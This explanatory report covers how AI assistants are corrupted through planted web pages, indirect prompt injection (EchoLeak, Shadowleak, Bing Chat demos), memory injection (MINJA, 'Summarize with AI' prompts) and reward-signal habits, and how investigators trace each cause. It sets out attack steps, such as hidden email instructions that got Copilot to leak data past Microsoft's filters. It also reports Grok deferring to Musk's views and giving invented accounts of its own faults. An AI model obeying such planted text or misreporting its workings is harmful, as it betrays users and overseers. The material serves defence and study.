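Press reports and databases often mistakenly describe these incidents as poisoned training data. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, gives "poisoned training or input data" as the cause. AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's model absorbed the story, and Schneier made the same mistake in his headline about the hot-dog hoax.

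The confusion is understandable. The Reddit group calls its own work poisoning and hopes to reach training data. Spider's Web notes that Reddit has a contract letting OpenAI train on its posts, so that hope isn't absurd. A user also sees the same false sentence whichever way it reached the answer.

DuckDuckGo's assistant probably retrieved the false claim from the web rather than learning it in training. The posts said Trump died on June 7, and DuckDuckGo's answer was in the news by June 25. Developers normally take months to train and test a model. Dellinger lists the models behind DuckDuckGo's AI features, and at least two of them, Claude 4.5 Haiku and gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025, before the Reddit group existed. It isn't public which model wrote the answer, but all of them come from other companies. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer within days, which it could hardly have done by retraining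 another company's model.

The citations are even better evidence because they show which pages the system fetched. The hot-dog hoax is a clearer case because Germain targeted search from the start.

If DuckDuckGo had believed the label, it might have switched to another supplier's model, which would then have read the same fake news site.

### Russia's Pravda network

The cause is harder to establish when a planted claim has been online for years. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages and have few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding the web to influence AI systems.

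*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), a study by Alyukov and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, disputes this. The researchers tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They think the chatbots referred to those sites mostly because their searches found little else on subjects that reliable sources hadn't covered, which are known as data voids.

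The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had pushed, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get propaganda. The Harvard study's lower figures are probably closer to that rate, although it also used a small set of questions.

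The explanations are also partly compatible. An attacker can find and fill a data void on purpose, as Germain did, and a propaganda network that publishes millions of articles will fill many without trying. The disagreement matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the network's influence comes from its volume, search companies should block its sites. If it comes from the lack of other coverage, blocking them leaves room for the next unreliable site, and it would help more to publish reliable coverage or have the assistant say that it found none. One test would be to publish an accurate article on a claim that only Pravda sites cover and see whether the chatbots' answers change.

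Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that planted pages can change answers even on topics that aren't data voids. Much has been written about brunch in Detroit, yet after exposure, between 30% and 89% of the reports on that topic named an invented restaurant. A list of recommendations can always include another entry, and no reliable source publishes a statement that a particular restaurant doesn't exist. Good coverage protects better against a false claim about a war or a president, because other pages are likely to contradict it.

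### What source filtering costs

The simplest defense is to ignore pages that anyone can edit. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight sites, Co-STORM retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search for replacements. The average quality score, which another model assigned, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the sources became slightly less varied.

The researchers conclude that blocking degrades the reports, and argue that their scores don't capture much of what readers lose, such as first-hand experience. That is plausible for questions about canceling Comcast, since former customers may know things the company doesn't advertise. But the loss they measured is tiny, and it seems well worth accepting for questions about medicines or savings.

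A more serious weakness of blocking eight sites is that planted pages can be hosted elsewhere. Germain used a personal website, and DuckDuckGo's answer cited a fake news station, so blocking Reddit would have removed neither page. An operator could instead allow only approved sources for certain facts. For example, an assistant that took phone numbers only from a company's own website would be much harder to use for a call-center scam, provided it could identify the real website.

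Filters that examine the text did badly in the same study. One standard method discards text that is hard to predict (high perplexity), because some older attacks used strings of words that no person would write. Here the planted recommendations were slightly more predictable than real users' comments, so the filter would have discarded the real comments first. Comparing the finished reports didn't help either, because the attack had changed only a sentence or two, so each altered report closely resembled the clean report on the same question.

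Zhang and colleagues also considered having a language model judge each retrieved passage. They calculated that doing this for the eight sites alone would require 7–11% more model calls. They didn't measure how many planted passages a judge would catch, so we can't yet rule out a filter that stops the attack with an acceptable number of extra calls.

Assistants could also exclude machine-written pages, which attackers can produce with little effort. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program flagged about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated, so these assistants evidently don't exclude such pages now. But this filter would remove some accurate pages and miss some false ones written by people, such as Germain's.

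Operators can't rely on the sites to remove planted content. Reddit told AdNews that its recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, but it has taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satire. That rule is sensible for human readers, but it doesn't help a search assistant that fails to recognize satire.

### Where marketing ends

Companies have spent decades trying to get their pages to the top of search results, and many now try to get into AI answers. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the Reddit group is doing much the same thing, and that whether this counts as poisoning or "a brand campaign" depends on who is looking. The techniques overlap, since a page with confident language, quotations and statistics may be more likely to end up in an AI answer whether its contents are true or invented.

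A useful test for contamination, whatever technique a page uses, is whether the assistant's operator would have kept the text out if it had known who wrote it and whether it was true. By this test, a capsule maker can list its real ingredients on its own website, in words chosen to suit a search engine, without contaminating the assistant's sources. A claim on the site that the capsule replaces blood pressure tablets would be contamination. So would a Reddit post by an employee posing as a satisfied customer, even if everything it said about the capsule were accurate, because the assistant would present an advertisement as a patient's experience.

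The hard cases are pages on which a company ranks itself first. Germain told Pierre-Louis about a study of requests for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's blog post that ranked the company first. Such a page may contain nothing false, and visitors can see whose blog it is, but people reading a chatbot's answer often can't or don't look. In that case, much of the fault lies with the assistant for leaving out the fact readers needed to judge how far to trust the ranking. An operator could fix this without blocking anything by having the assistant state that the recommendation comes from the seller.

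## When does retrieved text become an instruction, and when does it last?

Retrieved text becomes an instruction when the model follows it instead of just using it as information. The effect lasts if the assistant saves the text, or a summary of it, as a note that it reads in later sessions. Neither step changes the model's weights.

### Text to read and text to obey

Developers train assistants to carry out requests in ordinary language, and a request on a web page looks much like one from a user. A database can check that the entry in a date field is a date, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that no check of this kind works reliably on natural language, because it has no fixed structure.

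Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, first described how an attacker could exploit this and named the method indirect prompt injection. A third party plants the prompt where the assistant will fetch it, whereas in a jailbreak the user writes it. The paper compares processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code.

To test this on a real product, the researchers hid instructions in web pages on their own computers and had Bing Chat read them through a browser sidebar. Bing Chat normally ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it followed such prompts when they came from a page. One hidden prompt gave it the goal of learning the user's real name without scripting what to say. It made small talk with a researcher posing as a journalist, then asked whether the journalist wrote under a pen name. These were hand-picked examples from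 an early product, so they show what was possible in 2023 but give little evidence of how often it worked.

An instruction can do more damage than a false claim because it can redirect the assistant's actions. An article that falsely recommends the herbal capsule can lead the pharmacy's assistant to give bad advice about blood pressure. If the assistant can also read customers' order histories and send messages, a command hidden in an article could get it to send a customer's list of medicines to the capsule's maker, even if the customer had only asked about opening hours. Good sources are also less help against the command, because ten accurate pages about blood pressure would contradict the false claim but not an instruction to send a message.

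### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email, even if no employee clicked on anything. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's files. When an employee asked a relevant question about work, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email then led Copilot to put confidential details into a link in its answer. The employee's software loaded the link automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

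Microsoft had safeguards against this, and the attack got past all of them. Its detector for injected instructions missed the email because the text read like a request to a human colleague. A filter for outside links had a gap, and the software's list of permitted sites included a Microsoft service that would forward the web request.

According to Matsuoka, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, though the only known attack was a demonstration by researchers on the real product.

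Matsuoka also describes Shadowleak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers could have missed the theft. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August.

### How one exposure becomes lasting

EchoLeak didn't use persistent memory, so it worked only when the email was in Copilot's context, and deleting the email would have ended the attack. An attack that saves a note to the assistant's memory can continue after the email is deleted.

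If a page or message leads the pharmacy's assistant to save a note that a customer prefers the capsule, the software can place that note in the context weeks later, beside the customer's real preferences. If the note doesn't include its source, the model can't distinguish it from something the customer said.

In an early demonstration, Greshake and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simple store for notes. A planted prompt made the assistant talk like a pirate and save part of the prompt to its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes from the last conversation, when it started talking like a pirate again.

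The effect of a bad note outlasts the conversation, as it does with online learning, but the note is much easier to repair because people can read and delete it. Nobody can find a single bad lesson among billions of weights. The note also does nothing in sessions where the software doesn't retrieve it, and it usually affects only one user.

That last advantage disappears if an assistant keeps one memory for everybody. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested an attack called MINJA on agents with a shared memory. For each new question, these agents retrieved three to five similar past questions, with the reasoning used to answer them, as examples to follow. The attacker could only ask questions, like any other user. In a medical records system, the attacker's questions led the agent to store reasoning that treated patient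 A's data as filed under patient B. A later question about patient A could then return patient B's prescription.

Across agents for medical records, shopping and general knowledge, all using GPT-4 or GPT-4o, the attacker got 98.2% of the malicious records into memory. On average, 76.8% of other users' questions about the targeted patient, drug, product or term then led the agents to produce the attacker's reasoning. The rate was 57% for patient records and 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent. Performance on unrelated medical and shopping questions fell by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary quality test probably wouldn't reveal the attack.

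These rates may overstate how well the attack would work on a busy service. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the success rate on patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, probably because the honest records were so similar that they crowded out the planted ones. The rate stayed above 80% on the drug and shopping tasks, but nobody knows what would happen with a million records.

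### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses are already trying to plant notes in the memory of people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to do this. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, instructing it to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the companies gave health or financial advice, and one sold security products.

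Microsoft counted attempts and gave no success rate. It reported that results varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported in Copilot. The finding is good evidence that ordinary companies are willing to plant notes in assistants, but weak evidence that many assistants now contain them.

Strictly speaking, these links are adversarial prompting rather than retrieval contamination, because the company writes the prompt but the assistant receives it as a message from the user, who doesn't know what they are sending. The distinction matters for defense because an assistant that correctly trusts its user more than a web page will give the company's words the user's authority.

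### How often injections succeed now

The best recent models resist most injected instructions, but a persistent attacker can still succeed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks that involved using software tools. In one task, a user asks for help booking a tutoring session, and the attacker plants text in the booking system's reply to get the model to record blood pressure readings. A team of 16 attacking agents, all running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, shared notes and revised the planted text up to 320 times per task. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 100, in which each model did not obey the attacker.

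| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

The attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's ability. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts on every task. Attacks reused from a public competition also succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, so here too a good score against old attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

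The table probably overstates the risk to a customer of these products. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external defenses for the Gemini models and gave their attacker a score after every attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets no such feedback, though they could practice on their own account first. The planted instructions were also harmless by design, to test whether models would follow unauthorized commands. A model might refuse more often if it were told to steal a file.

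Other recent results range from 0% to about 90%, mostly because the tests differ. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. Mythos 5.1, the sister configuration of *Claude Fable 5.1*, is Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect injection.

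*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, tested mostly older models. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, and GPT-5 did worse than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) found success rates of 82–91% against coding agents that act on the physical world, including agents running on GPT-6 Astra. The ends of that range match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the test may have been small.

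The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for prompt injections of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. As with jailbreaks, the attempts weren't independent. If they had been, the last figure would have been about 99%.

### Training and labels

One defense is to train the model to rank instructions by source, with the operator's above the user's and both above anything in a retrieved document. SecurityBrief reports that Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on realistic injections so that it would ignore the planted command and carry out the user's original request. Gemini 4 Argon's lead over earlier models suggests that developers are making progress, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this kind of training.

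More training examples don't necessarily help. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain many copies of the same attack. Training also only changes how likely the model is to follow injected instructions. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from.

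Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text with tags and instructing the model never to follow commands inside them. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it works only if the model follows that instruction. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the planted text arrived as a tool's output, separate from the user's message, and most of the models still followed it.

### Separating reading from acting

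A stronger approach separates the part of the system that reads untrusted text from the part that decides what to do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Kurakin and colleagues list it among designs based on established computer security principles.

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant to find a clinic's opening hours and email them to her sister. In a design like CaMeL, one model receives only her request and writes a plan to fetch the clinic's page, extract the hours, and send them to the sister's address. A second model reads the page and returns the hours, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can block any action that would send private data to the wrong place. If the page contains a command to email a list of the customer's medicines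 to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but it can't send email, and no step in the plan sends that list.

This protects the customer even when the model fails to recognize the attack, which training and labels can't do. It doesn't make the page accurate, though, so the sister could still receive false opening hours. It also works poorly for some tasks. If the customer says "do whatever my doctor's email asks", the assistant can't make a complete plan before reading the email, and the email has to influence what happens next.

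Limiting permissions is simpler and works with any design. EchoLeak worked only because Copilot could read an outsider's email, access confidential files and produce a link that would send data out. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the theft but made Copilot somewhat less useful. An operator can also require a person to approve risky actions. The software has to enforce this, because the agents in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* never asked for confirmation before acting.

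### Memory that users can check

Microsoft advises people to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognize. Most assistants allow this, but few users will think to check after clicking a summary button. A better safeguard would be for the assistant to announce each new note, record which page or message it came from, and ask before saving anything from an outside source. The customer could then refuse the note about the capsule before it affected any advice.

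Automatic screening is less dependable. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect malicious queries before they reached memory. With a prompt written for the patient-record attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on that task but none of the 135 on the shopping task. With a general prompt, it caught 123 on the patient-record task and 53 on the shopping task, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patient records.

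Giving each user a separate memory is a better protection against MINJA. An attacker could still take over someone's account, as Dong and colleagues object, but that is much harder than asking a few questions and exposes only one person's memory.

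## How can investigators tell which route was taken?

Investigators can often identify the route by reproducing the fault, changing one part of the system and checking whether the fault goes away. The operator can do this best because it has the logs and can change the system's parts, while outsiders often have little more than screenshots.

### One change at a time

The operator should first save the complete context, the model version, the settings and the time of the answer. It should also pause any training on users' feedback, because nobody can reliably test a system that keeps changing.

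Investigators then have to check whether the behavior departs from the design. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies over sexualized images from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), they allege that the ability to produce such images was built in. If they are right, Grok was working as designed, and investigators have no corrupting influence to look for.

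The next step is to resend the saved context many times, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant makes the false claim about the capsule in 30 of 100 replays, and then in none of 20 replays with web search switched off. At a 30% rate, 20 clean answers in a row would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times. But if the original rate was 2%, this would happen by luck about two times in three, and the pharmacy would need about 150 clean answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

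Each test below starts from the full original setup and makes one change. The context tests come first because they take minutes and don't require another version of the model.

| Change | If the fault stops, the likely cause is | If it continues, this is not the only cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question in a clean session | A jailbreak, or drift in a long conversation | The earlier messages |
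| Remove the system prompt, then try the last good version | The operator's instructions | The current system prompt |
| Switch off memory | A stored note | Stored notes |
| Switch off retrieval | Fetched text, planted or not | Fetched text |
| Run an earlier checkpoint | Later training, perhaps on users' feedback | Training since that checkpoint |
| Run the model from before fine-tuning | The fine-tuning, or something dormant that it activated | The fine-tuning |
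| Remove or replace a suspected trigger | A backdoor, or ordinary sensitivity to wording | That particular trigger |

If the fault stops when a part is turned off, the investigator can also conclude that the remaining parts don't produce it by themselves. For example, if the pharmacy's assistant stops making the claim as soon as search is off, its weights alone aren't enough to explain the claim.

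Removing the system prompt is the easiest test to misread, because the prompt may have been preventing other bad behavior. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, gave more harmful answers without a system prompt. Restoring the last working prompt is therefore a fairer test than removing the prompt entirely.

All of the removal tests can fail if there are two causes and either is enough on its own. When a planted page and a stored note both contain the capsule claim, removing one leaves the other. The investigator should then start with the bare model and add the prompt, the note and the page one at a time.

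Finding an unknown trigger takes more work. If a 1,000-word input reliably sets off the fault, the investigator can cut it in half, see which half still causes it, and repeat, reaching a single word in about ten rounds. This fails if the trigger combines words from both halves, or if it is something the investigator forgot to save, such as the date.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's investigation of its models' goblin metaphors is unusually complete. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in a check of the model's verbal habits. The check showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming at the time.

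The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the goblins were appearing. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options, Nerdy, used a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives its relative rate:

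Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7

Everything else: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342

26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. If an internet fashion had caused these mentions, they would have appeared more evenly across all responses.

That ratio doesn't show whether the cause was the prompt, the training or the users. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding assistant, Codex, to compare responses the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some of which mentioned goblins or gremlins and some of which didn't. Because the task was the same, a difference in subject couldn't explain the result. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses that mentioned the creatures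 higher.

This still left a third of the goblin mentions unexplained, since they appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The reward applied only to Nerdy responses, but the same weights produce all responses, so the habit spread to the others.

The habit of mentioning goblins then spread to the next model, GPT-5.5, through its training data. Developers often fine-tune a model on examples that an earlier model wrote, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

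OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it could only add a prompt instruction not to mention goblins. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, so any user can run one of the tests in the table. If the model starts mentioning goblins again, the instruction was suppressing a habit that is still in the weights.

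The evidence that the reward signal was to blame is strong, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had trained two otherwise identical models, one with the signal and one without. Fewer goblins in a later model won't fully show which change was responsible, because OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the data at about the same time. Still, none of the five routes fits the evidence. The developer's own training was responsible, and users' votes, outside fine-tuning and planted text played no known part.

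### Three changes that looked like one

An operator's changes to the software around a model can be just as confusing. In early March 2026, users began to report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On March 4, the company lowered Claude's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. On March 26, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. On April 16, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of Claude's messages, which hurt its coding.

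The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One experiment changed how the product displayed Claude's reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the version customers used.

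Anthropic could quickly rule out the weights, because the same models were working normally for customers who reached them through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model. Several weeks of testing before release had found nothing wrong with the length limit in the prompt. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests using ablation, which meant removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring the difference. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company reversed the change on April 20.

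An investigator looking for a single cause could have fixed one of these faults, seen complaints continue, and wrongly ruled that fault out as a cause. Sorting the complaints by product, version and date would have helped, because the faults started and ended at different times.

### Grok in February and May 2025

The system prompt also played a central role in several incidents involving Grok, which replies publicly to users on X, Musk's social network. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes the first incident of 2025. In February, users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation, and Grok referred to an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump.

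Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, confirmed that an employee had made the change and said the company had reversed it. When Fortune (2025) tried the same prompts for an article published the next day, Grok said that Musk amplifies disinformation. The instruction, Babuschkin's confirmation and the different answer after the reversal all support the explanation that the change had altered Grok's answers.

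On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and restored the earlier version. The symptoms fit that account, because a jailbreak would not have affected so many unrelated users, and poisoned training data would not normally cause behavior that appears one day and disappears the next.

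The public evidence is weaker than in February, though. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* points out that xAI disclosed neither the wording of the change nor who made it. Grok produced some wording when users asked, but a model can invent such wording. xAI also blamed the change for a Grok reply that cast doubt on whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. That explanation is harder to judge, because an instruction about South Africa wouldn't obviously lead to Holocaust denial.

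### Grok in July 2025

The July incident is hard to trace to one route because it has too many plausible causes. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes. xAI had made two changes to Grok's instructions within a few days.

The first was public. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had added a line that allowed Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed this line on July 8.

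xAI blamed the second change, which was not public. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), says that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally added a set of obsolete instructions. They were active for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put the earlier posts in a thread ahead of its own values and to reinforce any hate speech in them.

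Musk first gave a simpler explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that he later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it, which is close to xAI's explanation. Both of Musk's explanations blame users for at least some of the posts, and there is evidence for this. NPR found neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. The reply that named Hitler also answered a leading question about which historical figure could best "deal with this problem".

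Goading doesn't explain everything Grok posted. The historian Angus Johnston wrote that Grok had started one of the most widely shared examples itself, in an objection that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished in part. No one in the thread had posted anything bigoted before it did, and several users argued with Grok afterwards. The Decoder also reported antisemitic replies with no clear prompting.

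Echoing doesn't fully explain them either. In one thread, a troll account with the surname Steinberg had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". The post was cruel but, by Czopek's description, not antisemitic, and Grok added the antisemitism by making an issue of the surname. An instruction to match a post's tone might explain a cruel reply, but it wouldn't explain the prejudice. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that chatbots' models first train on unfiltered online text and that the changes to Grok seemed to have made it more likely to reproduce toxic content. On this view, the prejudice was already in the weights and the new instructions brought it out.

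The timing makes the obsolete instructions a more likely cause of Grok's praise for Hitler than the published line. After the published change, users noticed a milder shift. Fortune (2025) describes Grok telling a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and one expert attributed the shift to the new instructions. The praise for Hitler came after the update on the night of July 7. But the timing isn't conclusive, because nobody has published an hourly count of abusive posts, and xAI removed the published line on the same day it took Grok offline.

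One of the three lines that xAI blamed also encouraged much the same attitude as the line it had just published on purpose. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the company's explanation a flimsy excuse and traces the incident to Musk's attempts to build his politics into the model. The article notes that the revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims if they had empirical support. This is a good objection to treating the episode as pure accident, but it doesn't show that xAI's technical account is wrong.

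The best explanation is that xAI's changes to the instructions caused the outbreak and that users' prompts made some of the posts worse. There is no good evidence that Grok's weights changed that night. xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying model and that other services using the model were unaffected. Confirming this would settle the point, but outsiders can't check it. xAI published no results from its ablations. It could run the saved threads with neither set of instructions, with each one alone and with both, then report how often each version produced hate speech. Repeating the test without the users who goaded Grok would show how much they contributed.

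### Later Grok incidents

"MechaHitler" next appeared by a different route. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, users asked it for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found the meme about the earlier incident and gave that as its name. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and the new instructions, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Grok had misused retrieved text, but this wasn't contamination in the usual sense, because people had posted the meme as news and jokes rather than to mislead a search tool. Replacing Grok 3 with Grok 4 didn't prevent this because the text was on the web.

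Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The Decoder reports that Grok 4's system prompt contained no instruction to do so. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for the company's. Grok 4 had just come out, so the flaw was probably present at release.

In November 2025, Grok began giving Musk absurd praise, and he blamed "adversarial prompting". Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that some of the questions seemed straightforward. A good test would have been to ask Grok a neutral question in a new conversation. If it produced the same praise, the users' prompts could not have been the main cause.

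In August 2026, users manipulated Grok into falsely accusing Musk of a crime and calling for his assassination. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) reports that they had put the statements in their own profiles, which Grok then repeated. This was adversarial prompting by an indirect path if the person asking had also written the profile, and retrieval contamination if someone else had written it. An investigator could tell which it was by asking the same question from another account, and then again after emptying the profile.

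Later that month, some users of Grok's website received paragraphs of meaningless text. Souly and colleagues' backdoor also produced gibberish, but the symptoms here suggest an ordinary technical fault. Сизов (2026) reports in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* that starting again often fixed the problem, that journalists couldn't reproduce it and that Grok's account on X was unaffected. A few users kept getting gibberish after several attempts, so the clean-session test wasn't decisive. xAI didn't reply to the journalists' questions.

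Grok's own explanations for several of these incidents deserve little weight. In February, it correctly described an instruction in its context. In July, it blamed "an earlier model iteration", but xAI said the model hadn't changed. *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that it blamed a "prompt-injection glitch" in August 2026. A model can sometimes repeat its instructions, but it has no log of its training or of the software around it, so its statements about them are guesses.

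### Tracing an answer to its source

Retrieved text is the easiest source to trace if the operator keeps a log of every passage the model received. The investigator can search the log for the false claim, remove the passages that contain it and ask the model the same question again. Citations are a weaker substitute for a log because a model may cite a page that doesn't support its claim, as DuckDuckGo's assistant did with the ABC News report, or use a page without citing it.

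Tracing an answer to training data is much harder. With access to the data, an investigator can search for phrases from the answer. A match shows that the model could have learned the claim there, but the same claim may appear in thousands of other documents, and a search for exact words will miss paraphrases. OpenAI's search for goblins worked well because that habit, unlike flattery, consisted of a few unusual words. Even so, someone had to work out that most mentions of frogs were unrelated to the habit.

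Investigators can also use mathematical methods to approximate how much a model's answer would change if a particular document had been left out of its training. The direct test is to retrain the model without the document, which is practical for a small fine-tuning job but far too expensive for most pretraining runs. A company can therefore get much better evidence about suspect fine-tuning data than about suspect web data used in pretraining.

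Backdoor scanners look for signs of planted behavior without tracing it to a document. The probes that caught the sleeper agents read the model's internal activity, which requires access to the weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a method by Zanbaghi and colleagues that looks for changes in a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. This method can work without access to the weights, but only if someone has reliable answers from before the change.

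### Measuring drift

Kaplan's work addresses the simpler question of whether a model's general tendencies, which he calls its disposition, have changed at all. One of his tests measures self-interest, for example by checking whether the model turns down resources its task doesn't need. It has 30 questions, each worded six ways, and another model labels the answers.

The investigator first measured the noise by having each version of a model answer every question twice. The two scores typically differed by about three percentage points, even though nothing had changed between runs. Many reports of drift ignore this noise. Telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

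Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared each resulting model with a copy trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the bad advice from that of fine-tuning in general. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers, and he tested it with reasoning on and off. The table shows the change in its share of acceptable answers about self-interest, in percentage points.

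| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
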